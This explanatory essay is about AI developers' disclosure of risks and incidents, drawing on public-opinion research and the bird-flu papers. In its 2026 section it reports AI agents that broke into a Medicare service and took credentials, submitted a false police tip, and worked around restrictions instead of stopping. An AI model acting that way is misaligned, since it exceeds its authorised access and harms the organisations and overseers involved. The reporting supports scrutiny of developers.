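People do sometimes overreact. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the governor advised pregnant women and young children living within five miles to leave. Well over 100,000 people left, far more than the advice covered, and many of them lived further away. Most drove off calmly to stay with relatives. The plant's operator and the authorities had given confusing and contradictory accounts for days, so leaving was a fairly sensible precaution.

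Clarke and Caron Chess argue in *Elites and Panic* (2008) that officials' fear of panic can do damage, because officials who expect people to panic are more likely to hide what they know. When the truth comes out, people have less reason to believe the next reassurance.

All this research is about fires, bombs and storms. Warnings about AI usually describe something slower and harder to picture, so the evidence is only indirect. It still counts against the idea that bad news makes ordinary people panic.

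Financial markets are a harder case. Depositors who hear that a bank is in trouble may be acting sensibly when they withdraw their savings, because whoever waits could lose everything. But together they can ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived. Like Hirshleifer's farmers, each is reacting to what the others will do. The cryptography announcement of December 2026 unsettled markets in a similar way. Governments deal with bank runs mainly by guaranteeing deposits in advance, which lets them publish bad news about a bank without starting a run. Before the cryptography announcement, the companies could have prepared banks and regulators to answer the obvious questions that day.

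### Hasty or partisan laws

The fear of bad regulation is better supported than the fear of panic. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in 2011, Germany shut eight reactors within months and set a date for closing the rest. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the coal and gas burned instead caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year through air pollution. Germany had already planned to give up nuclear power, so the accident isn't responsible for the whole policy. People who expect AI to cure diseases fear that voters who have read about a few alarming incidents will similarly ban something that would have saved many lives.

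In the invented example, the government or the voters behind it could learn the truth and still ban a safe technology out of fear, or permit a dangerous one because they like its benefits or trust its maker. The table shows the average result at two levels of danger. At 10%, the best uninformed choice is to permit the technology.

| The public's state of knowledge | 20% chance of danger | 10% chance of danger |
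|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, best single choice | 0 | 4 |
| Informed, no mistakes | 8 | 9 |
| Informed, bans 25% of safe technologies | 6 | 6.75 |
| Informed, bans 60% of safe technologies | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Informed, permits 50% of dangerous technologies | 3 | 6.5 |

An overcautious public does worse than an ignorant one in only one of these cases, where the danger is small and people ban 60% of safe technologies. At a 10% risk, the two do equally well when the overcautious public bans about 56% of safe technologies. At a 20% risk there is no break-even point, because an ignorant public would do best to ban everything. Anyone who wants to keep people ignorant to prevent overreaction therefore has to believe both that the technology is probably safe and that the public would probably ban it even if it were. A company that believes its technology is probably safe could publish its evidence.

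These figures make ignorance look better than it is in one respect, because they are based on the assumption that uninformed people make the best choice available. People who know little about AI still vote, and legislators still write laws. Without a reliable account of how models fail, they will rely on films, rumours and whatever lobbyists tell them.

If people decide entirely by party, new facts don't change their decisions, so publishing them by itself neither helps nor harms. It does harm only if the facts deepen the division, for example because one party adopts them as a slogan and the other feels obliged to deny them. That could happen with AI. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations improve people's judgement or only harden their existing views.

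Hiding a problem can also make hasty laws more likely, because legislators then first hear about it in a scandal. A government that has received regular reports of small failures has time to work out which rules would help.

### What delay cost in 2026

Australia had such a scandal in September. In June an OpenAI agent was trying to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the agent couldn't find the figures, so it broke into a statistics service belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent was a test model without the safety measures in OpenAI's public products. It ran commands on the server, copied internal files and left some of its own files there.

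Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent got in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of old training and test runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office didn't hear until nine days after the email was sent, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 24 September.

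OpenAI was unaware of the breach for about 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email, then knew for at least 29 days without telling Services Australia. Better monitoring would have saved more time than greater openness, but those 29 days were the easiest to avoid, and they left the flaw open to anyone else who found it. A telephone call in August would have let the agency fix the flaw before attackers heard about it, without OpenAI having to tell the public at the same time.

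OpenAI took even longer to tell some of the others. According to Stanciuc, it notified Victoria's health department on 10 September, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day Albanese's announcement made the news in Australia.

The known harm was small. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage, and OpenAI says the agents took no records about individual patients or crimes. But OpenAI's first account needed correcting. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, whereas Stanciuc writes that the model took login credentials from the Medicare service.

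The delay also cost OpenAI some trust. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that Albanese complained to Altman about the slow disclosure. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and called the breach a new kind of cyber incident. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, quotes Kwon as saying that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". This suggests the company had waited until it knew more. Waiting can prevent false alarms, but the email was still incomplete after four weeks, so OpenAI might as well have sent a warning in August and corrected it later.

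Kwon promised immediate notification in future and said OpenAI would support laws mandating breach reporting. Australia's response hasn't been especially hasty so far. The government has set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review, and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

At the same hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said that his company would have told the government about any such breach "within a matter of days or sooner". The next day, Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police about something one of its models had done in July, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

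Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form on a police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website's records showed that the tip had been marked as spam, and it never reached the police. The police learned of the incident 81 days after it happened. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports their complaint that Anthropic hadn't informed them for months. How much of the delay was avoidable depends on when Anthropic first noticed the tip.

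Anthropic published the case along with several others in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It attributed most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, and said it was changing its training. It described the real-world impact as minimal. It withheld the names of the organisations involved and some other details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This secrecy is reasonable, since each organisation had been told, but it means outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word for how small the impact was.

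Prompt disclosure had already proved useful that summer. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and within nine days Anthropic had published three cases in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic found it in August only because it was gathering records to share with METR. For about seven months, the affected organisation could have known about the intrusion only by detecting it itself.

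## Testing whether explaining AI improves public judgement

Readers need a rough idea of how AI agents work to judge what it means that one broke into a government website. If they think programmers wrote the agent's rules, even an honest report may mislead them into expecting the faulty rule to be corrected within days. Readers who know that the agent's behaviour came out of training will expect the repair to take longer and to be less certain.

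### What people believe about chatbots

In August 2025 two American organisations, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research, asked 2,301 adults multiple-choice questions about AI. Mishra (2026) analysed their data in *How do people think AI works*. Of those asked, 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text, but only 39% knew that AI learns to write from huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers had given it rules for how to write.

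People did worst on a question about what a chatbot does when asked something. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it uses learned patterns to guess which words should come next. Random guessing among the four answers would have scored 25%. Another 45% thought the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% answering correctly and 44% choosing the database.

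This mistake could matter in everyday use, because someone who imagines a database may assume that a person checked the answer before storing it. Only 51% of those surveyed knew that saying an AI "hallucinates" means it makes things up.

The question has its own weaknesses, though. Many chatbots can search the web, so a user who has seen one do it has some reason to answer that it looks things up, even though the model still composes the reply. The correct answer, that the model guesses the next word, can also mislead. It applies equally to the model that found the attack on HAWK, but it sounds so trivial that someone could answer correctly and still wrongly conclude that AI is too simple to be dangerous.

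People also lack words for what chatbots do. In interviews in the United States and India for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, many used words for human activities, such as "thinking" and "reading". In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026), about three in ten Americans named chatbots as the first technology that comes to mind as AI, and only 3% named search engines. Many people apparently see chatbots as a new kind of technology but imagine them working like something they already know.

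### How worried people are

Americans are using AI more, but few expect it to benefit society. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that chatbot use is at a record high. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* reports that the share of adults using them rose from 33% to 49% in two years. It adds that 16% expect AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expect a negative one.

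Most Americans also distrust those in charge of AI. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% of the 5,119 adults in Pew's survey did not trust companies to manage AI responsibly, and 67% doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. In a CNN poll reported by Good Morning America, 69% of Americans had little or no trust in AI companies to do what is best for their users.

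These general figures combine opinions that vary widely between uses of AI. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 57% of Americans expected AI to help medical research, but only 19% expected it to help the economy and 5% expected it to help relations with China. People who reject AI in one field may welcome it in another, so general support for AI is a poor measure of whether they have understood it.

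### Which facts people need

People need the facts about AI that are relevant to their decisions as users and voters. Most of these facts wouldn't help anyone build a model, and few people need to know how to train one.

| Fact about AI methods | Question it bears on | Is it a recipe? |
|---|---|---|
| A model composes answers from learned patterns | When should people check an answer before relying on it? | No |
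| Training produces a model's behaviour, and nobody writes it line by line | Can a developer promise how a model will behave? | No |
| Test questions can end up in the training data | How much does a high test score prove? | No |
| Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model | Can a developer withdraw a dangerous model? | No |
| Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips | Could a government find out who is building one? | No |
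| The exact mix of training data and the training settings | Did the developer use private or copyrighted material? | Partly |

The second fact changes what people can reasonably demand from a developer. A company can promise to test a model, watch how it behaves and withdraw it from customers if something goes wrong. It can't honestly promise that the model will never break a rule, because training only makes behaviours more or less likely. A voter who understands this has a reason to ask for monitoring and incident reports as well as a law against bad behaviour.

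Only the last row contains anything like a recipe, and even there a developer could answer the copyright question by listing its sources without revealing how it mixed and filtered them. The Smyth Report made a similar distinction for the atomic bomb. A developer that cites safety for keeping its methods secret therefore still has no reason to leave the other rows unexplained.

General facts about AI aren't enough to judge a particular model. People may know that training can produce unwanted behaviour, but they need the developer's risk evidence to know how often a given model misbehaves.

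### Knowing less and wanting AI more

The seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) mostly show that people who understand AI less are keener to use it. When four groups were asked to predict the relationship, between 64% and 74% of each group expected the opposite. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company would have aimed new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

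The researchers measured AI literacy, meaning tested knowledge of how AI works rather than experience using it. In all but the first study, participants took a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions.

| Sample | What the researchers compared with AI literacy | People with lower literacy were |
|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Welcoming attitudes to AI products | More receptive |
| 234 students | Willingness to use AI for written assignments | More receptive |
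| 401 online workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months | More frequent users |
| 1,006 US adults | Preferring AI to a person for five tasks | More receptive |
| 1,000 online participants | Welcoming attitudes to AI products | Slightly more receptive |
| 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a person for 26 tasks | More receptive, but less so for objective tasks |
| 1,006 online participants | Preferring AI to a person for ten tasks | More receptive for "human" tasks, less for others |

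In the study of 1,006 US adults, a sample that matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and region, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they would rather have a person or an AI do things like inventing a recipe or a funny story. Ten more correct answers on the 25-question test were associated with a shift of about one point towards the person. The link was much weaker in the study of 1,000 online participants.

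Tully and colleagues think the reason is that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. Participants with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this accounted statistically for part of their enthusiasm. The link also depended on the task, as it should if they are right. People who knew less were keener on AI for tasks that seemed to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour, while people who knew more were keener on it for tasks that didn't.

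The less knowledgeable participants were also more afraid of what AI might do to humanity and thought it less capable. People can enjoy being amazed, which could explain why these participants still wanted to use something they found alarming and not very good.

Participants in these studies weren't taught anything about AI, so the results don't show what effect explaining it would have. People who already know about AI may differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure, although the link remained after they controlled for general knowledge and enthusiasm for technology. The comparison between countries is the weakest evidence because it used an index of AI jobs, skills and courses, which reflects how many specialists a country has more than what ordinary citizens know.

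The results do give companies a commercial reason to explain less. Tully and colleagues warn that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal. They go further in the abstract in Bocconi University's archive, suggesting that "maintaining an aura of magic around AI could be beneficial for adoption". A company that acted on this suggestion would stay silent about how its products work for reasons unrelated to attackers.

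### Information changed minds and experience didn't

To find out what changes people's views, researchers have to randomly assign what each person learns. One team did this in 2023 with more than 1,500 American workers on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers first said whether they supported having algorithms instead of officials make government decisions, such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and sending inspectors to look for illegal building work.

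Three days later the workers learned which of two jobs they would get, one of which paid three times as much as the other. The researchers assigned the jobs at random, but told some workers that an algorithm had chosen and others that a named member of staff had. The work was the same in both jobs, and each worker rated the tone of eight short comments, which were mostly favourable to AI, mostly unfavourable to AI, or about fashion. Four to seven days later, the workers were surveyed again, apparently by a different employer.

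Having an algorithm as a boss had no detectable effect on workers' views on AI in government, even when the algorithm had denied them the better job. Workers did notice the algorithm, since those who had one as a boss were less satisfied and put in less effort, but they didn't connect this experience with how government should use AI. This fits Mishra's finding that regular chatbot users know no more than other people about how chatbots answer questions. A developer therefore can't assume that giving everyone access to AI will teach the public how to govern it.

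The comments changed workers' views, though not by much. Compared with workers who read about fashion, those who read favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to send more building inspectors, and those who read unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. The comments had little effect on views about parole and restraining orders, the decisions workers most wanted a human to make.

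Sceptics who read favourable comments became more supportive, and supporters who read unfavourable ones became less supportive. Defenders of silence sometimes argue that facts only harden existing views, but that didn't happen here. Republicans and Democrats in this sample had similar views on AI in government, though, and the researchers warned that people might be less open if the parties took sides.

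The experiment doesn't show that anyone's judgement improved. The researchers made one group more favourable to AI inspectors and another less favourable, just by choosing what to show them. If there is a right answer about the inspectors, at most one group can have moved closer to it.

### How true facts can mislead

One-sided information can have larger effects than this, at least for a few minutes. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested it on 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with other measures. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. A control group read neither.

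Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group's average was 8.5. The favourable text raised ratings by about 21 points on average, and the unfavourable one lowered them by about 29. Citing a scientist rather than a news article made almost no difference.

The texts also affected support for government policies. Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling rose by 15 points after the favourable text and fell by 6 after the unfavourable one. Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies rose by 5 points after the unfavourable text and fell by 4 after the favourable one, though the 4-point fall could be due to chance.

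Both texts drew on published research, and they don't contradict each other, because one is about controlling buildings and the other is mainly about chatbots. People who had read about buildings became more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, by 8 points on the same 200-point scale, even though an efficient heating system is no reason to buy one. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people put very different technologies into one category called "AI". If so, these participants learned something true and drew a mistaken conclusion from it. Good's theorem applies only to ideal decision-makers, who would not make this mistake.

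Participants in every group that read a text also rated themselves as less well informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, by about 4 to 5 points out of 100. They may have realised how little they knew, which would be progress.

No group read both texts, so the experiment can't show whether a balanced account would have left people with a sounder view. It also measured opinions right after people read the texts, and some of the effect may have worn off by the next day. But it shows how far a company could move opinion without saying anything false. If a developer publishes the tests its model passed and withholds the ones it failed, readers are in the same position as the people who saw only one text.

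### What happens when people discuss AI

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced reading material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The second survey is supposed to show what the public would think if it had time to consider the matter.

*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in Norway. A group of 118 people discussed whether the authorities should use AI to help settle refugees, decide on parole, and choose which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work. Norway wasn't yet using AI for any of these decisions. A control group of 89 discussed how to capture and store carbon dioxide instead. The events took place online in June and September 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Arnesen explains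 in *Enhancing public sector AI* that each lasted five hours, with an automated moderator guiding the small groups.

The AI group became more supportive of all three uses, while the control group hardly changed. The difference was between 0.85 and 1 point on a seven-point scale, according to the paper's supplementary tables. On parole, the AI group's average rose from 3.6 (mild opposition) to 4.5 (mild support).

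This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that people who know more about AI are less keen on it. Tully and colleagues' more knowledgeable participants preferred AI for tasks that didn't seem to need human qualities, and predicting how long someone will be on sick leave is arguably one of these. Deciding on parole fits that description less well, and it remained the least popular of the three uses in Norway.

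The Norwegian result has two main weaknesses. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 24,000 people invited took part, and 61% of participants had a higher education, compared with 37% of everyone invited. More importantly, participants' ratings of their own knowledge of AI rose by about 0.4 on a five-point scale, but nobody tested whether they had learned anything, or had learned it correctly. The control group rules out the possibility that a day of discussion makes people more favourable to everything, but the result could still reflect how persuasive these particular experts and briefing papers were.

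A larger exercise on chatbots had a similar result. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a forum of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with a control group in each country. Participants discussed questions such as whether chatbots should seem human and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with them. Afterwards they had a more positive view of AI, especially those who had known little about it, and the views of users and non-users had moved closer together. Meta, which makes chatbots, was a partner in the forum. Its involvement makes the choice of briefing papers and experts more important, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

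In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* (October 2025), participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, for example in hiring, healthcare and housing. The law doesn't deal with chatbots. The national sample had 202 participants and a control group of 273, and a separate Colorado sample had 52 participants and a control group of 67.

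Samples of this size can detect only fairly large changes. If about half of each group supports a proposal, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 9 percentage points between the national groups and up to 18 between the Colorado ones. Surveying the same people before and after narrows these margins, but a modest change of opinion in Colorado would still be hard to distinguish from chance. Stanford FSI describes a further poll in November 2025, in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. Meta and Microsoft were among the companies involved.

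According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, moderated discussion among people with different views appears to reduce polarisation, while information alone sometimes backfires on contested subjects. Most of the evidence for this comes from in-person meetings, whereas the polls on AI mostly took place online.

The effects can last, at least outside AI. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues followed more than 500 American voters who had spent a weekend discussing five national issues. About a year later, their voting intentions still differed from those of a control group. But few people will spend a weekend discussing AI. Most will learn about it from headlines, advertisements and the products themselves, which are much more like the one-sided texts.

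### Whether distrust is only a lack of knowledge

Scientists and companies often blame public distrust of a technology on ignorance, and expect people to accept the technology once they understand it. Critics call this the deficit model. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues tested this model by combining 193 surveys from 40 countries in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*. People who knew more science had slightly more favourable attitudes to it, but the link was weak.

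On divisive subjects, people who know more can even disagree more. In 2012, Dan Kahan and colleagues tested about 1,500 Americans on science and arithmetic and asked them how serious a risk climate change was. The highest scorers were the most divided rather than the most worried, with egalitarians more worried and people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom less so. Kahan argues that people who are good at reasoning use the skill to defend the views of their own group. Other explanations are possible, because this was a single survey and nobody taught the participants anything. Still, the result suggests that AI literacy may not bring people together if AI becomes a party issue.

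Distrust can also be well founded. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on sheep farms in the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Government scientists expected restrictions on selling the sheep to last about three weeks. They had relied on evidence from clay soils, which hold on to caesium, but in the peaty soil of the hills, plants could still absorb it and pass it to the sheep. Some restrictions lasted until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they distrusted the scientists partly because the scientists had ignored what farmers knew about their own land, a grievance that lessons in nuclear physics would not have resolved.

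Much of the distrust in Pew's survey may also have little to do with how AI works. Good Morning America reports that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026. A loss of knowledge about AI is unlikely to explain that rise. A simpler explanation is that a Republican administration took office in between.

People may likewise distrust the companies because of their conduct. An Australian who learned that OpenAI took weeks to report the Medicare breach could reasonably trust the company less, and understanding neural networks wouldn't be a reason to reconsider. OpenAI could only answer that complaint with evidence that it now reports breaches promptly.

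The deficit model is partly right. An explanation might help someone who mistakenly believes that a chatbot looks up checked answers. But it is an error to treat more trust as proof that the explanation worked. In Tully and colleagues' studies, people who knew more were less afraid of AI but also less eager to use it, so even the direction of the change depends on whether researchers ask about fear or eagerness.

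### Measuring judgement instead of opinion

To find out whether people's judgement has improved, researchers need to ask questions whose answers they can check. They can easily measure whether opinions have changed, but the change may be for the worse.

The simplest judgements to test are about using AI. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a user has to decide which answers to accept. The user decides well by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

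| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Heard a general warning and accepts half of each kind | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Learned where chatbots tend to fail | 75 | 15 | 90 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a survey of attitudes would show that both the general warning and the specific lesson made people more cautious, but only a test of their decisions would show that the warning did harm.

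Researchers can also ask people for probabilities. If someone gives a probability *p* that an answer is right, their Brier score is (1 − *p*)² if it is right and *p*² if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time on some subject. A user who always says 90% will average 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, while one who always says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Nobody can improve their expected score by claiming more or less confidence than they have. The same method would work for predictions about AI itself, such as whether a new model will pass a certain test or whether a company will report a serious incident within a year.

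Political questions are harder because people can understand a proposal and still disagree about it. But researchers can check whether people know what a proposed law would require, and whether their views respond to relevant facts and ignore irrelevant ones. The people who wanted a chatbot after reading about heating failed to ignore irrelevant facts. Researchers can also give two groups the same balanced facts in opposite orders. If the groups end up with different views, the order has influenced them more than the facts.

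Tully and colleagues only tested people's knowledge, and the Norwegian researchers only taught people, so a better experiment would do both. It would randomly assign people to read an explanation of how AI works, a one-sided text, a balanced text or nothing, then test their knowledge, decisions and predictions immediately and again about a month later. Until someone does this, the evidence supports the claim that information changes views on AI, but not that it improves them.

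### Many voters and one mistake

Even a small improvement in each person's judgement could matter a great deal in a vote. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group that has to choose between two options, one of which is right. If each of *n* voters (an odd number) independently has a probability *p* of choosing correctly, the probability that the majority is right is

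Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. With 101 voters, each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. Large groups magnify whatever tendency their members have.

This result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, depends on voters making their mistakes independently, so that the mistakes tend to cancel out. Under that condition, explaining AI could help a lot, since raising each voter's chance of being right from 45% to 55% would change the majority in a large group from probably wrong to probably right. But if many voters share a false belief, they will all make the same mistake on the same question.

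Suppose voters share a misconception that misleads them on a quarter of the questions they face and makes no difference to the rest. Each voter is right 25% of the time on the questions it affects and 65% of the time on the others. On average, each voter is still right 55% of the time.

| Voters | Independent, each right 55% of the time | Independent, each right 45% of the time | Shared misconception, each right 55% on average |
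|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 75% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 75% |

When voters share a misconception, adding more of them stops improving the majority's accuracy at 75%, because the majority almost always gets the same quarter of the questions wrong. Staff reviewing their company's safety plan have the same problem when they all share an assumption.

The belief that chatbots look up exact answers in a database could work this way. Suppose people vote on whether hospitals may act on a chatbot's advice without a doctor checking it, and that checking is necessary. If the 45% who hold this belief all vote against checks, and each of the others is right 70% of the time, the average voter is right 38.5% of the time. A majority of 101 such voters would be right only about 1% of the time. If a good explanation halved the number who hold the belief, the average would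 rise to 54% and the majority would be right about 80% of the time. Not everyone with the wrong idea would vote the wrong way, so the true effect would be smaller.

The theorem also assumes that one option is right, which may be true when people disagree only about whether a safeguard works. But when they disagree about how much danger to accept in return for better medicine, there may be no right answer for the majority to find.

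Secrecy makes people more likely to share the same mistakes. If only the developer knows how a model was made and how it behaves, journalists, teachers and politicians all have to rely on what the developer tells them. One misleading statement can then give millions of voters the same false belief. Outside researchers who can examine the evidence will also make mistakes, but they are less likely to all make the same one.

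## Choosing what to publish, to whom and when

Outside researchers can correct a developer's mistakes only if the developer shows them its evidence. But the developer can still publish a finding later, publish only part of it, or share it only with people who can use it to protect others.

| Choice | What speaks for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone can check the work and build on it | Nobody can take it back |
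| Delay | Defenders get time to prepare | The secret gets out early, or nobody uses the time |
| Staged release | The developer can look for misuse before releasing more | Misuse is hard to see, and rivals may copy the next stage first |
| Summary without the recipe | The public gets the warning and weaker attackers don't get the details | Strong rivals may need only the warning, and outsiders can't check it |
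| Access for selected defenders | People who can fix a problem hear of it first | Someone has to choose them, and they may be too few or too slow |
| Confidential access for a regulator or legislature | People with legal powers see the evidence | They may lack the expertise, and the public can't tell what they did with it |
| Full openness between rivals | Competitors can catch each other's mistakes | Companies lose their trade secrets, and covert projects can copy them |
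| Silence | Attackers learn nothing from the company | Others may find out anyway, and mistakes go uncorrected |

OpenAI's GPT-2 was an early example of staged release, but students replicated the largest version before OpenAI published it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, still recommend staged release for some powerful models, along with monitored access for researchers and auditors. They expect openly released weights to favour attackers more as models become more capable. A developer also can't undo the release, because people who want to misuse the model will keep the old version even if the developer later offers a safer one.

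Because publication can't be undone, a company has good reason to start with a smaller disclosure when the danger is unclear. It can publish more later. This is a weaker reason to withhold evidence of risks. If other companies never hear about a dangerous flaw and build it into their own models, the damage may be just as permanent.

### A delay that outsiders can check

When a company delays publication, readers have to trust it not to change its account before then. Anthropic partly addresses this problem for the flaws its models find in other people's software by using a hash function, which turns any document into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the document changes the whole string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the document.

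Anthropic (2026) publishes a string computed from the details of each flaw it has reported or plans to report, then reveals those details once the people responsible have had time to fix the flaw. Anyone can then run the details through the same function and check whether the result matches the published string.

A developer could do the same with a safety test, publishing the hash when it releases a model and the results a year later. A match would prove that nobody had altered the results, but not that they were complete, because a company could hash both a flattering report and an alarming one, then reveal only the first. Anthropic makes this harder by leaving withdrawn entries on its list. The dates on that list are less reliable, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash.

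### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams of virologists made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin and Tokyo. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams, partly to learn whether the virus could evolve in nature to spread this way.

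The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed the papers before publication. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes more than five weeks of argument and hundreds of emails. On 21 November the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. It had never recommended such a restriction before. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked redaction in principle but became convinced that the experiments were too easy to repeat. The advice wasn't binding, but according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, both journals held the papers back.

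The board wanted health officials everywhere to know that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus, without telling anyone how to make one. But no system existed for deciding who could see the withheld details. Officials in countries where the virus was circulating might need the list of mutations to check local birds for them. NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective access quickly. Withholding the data could also endanger a new international agreement to share flu samples. Officials in Indonesia, where bird flu had ruined poultry farmers, saw redaction as the United States keeping useful information to itself.

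In March 2012 the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the majority no longer thought the papers would allow misuse in the near future, because none of the mutant viruses appeared to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New evidence also suggested that knowing the mutations could help people monitor the virus in the wild.

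The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus looked as dangerous as the natural strain. They also doubted that health officials could soon use information about the mutations, because existing monitoring was too slow to catch a fast-spreading virus. The two sides had read the same papers but disagreed about the offence-defence balance.

The reversal doesn't prove that the first advice was wrong about the danger. By the time of the vote, redaction was no longer practical, so the board could only recommend publishing Fouchier's paper in full or not at all. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access. The board asked the government to create a way to share sensitive results with people who had a legitimate need for them. It also wanted scientists to consider these risks early in a project.

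AI companies have an easier task in some ways, because they own their findings and can choose recipients by private contract. But a company that starts looking for trustworthy recipients only after it has made a dangerous discovery may also have to choose between telling everyone and telling no one.

### Access for defenders only

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations the model so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June, when Anthropic expanded the project.

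Anthropic says one partner, the security company Palo Alto Networks, put over five times as many fixes as usual into a release. Outsiders can't count the fixes the partners made to their own products. They can follow only Anthropic's separate search of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. These were Anthropic's figures on 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
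|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
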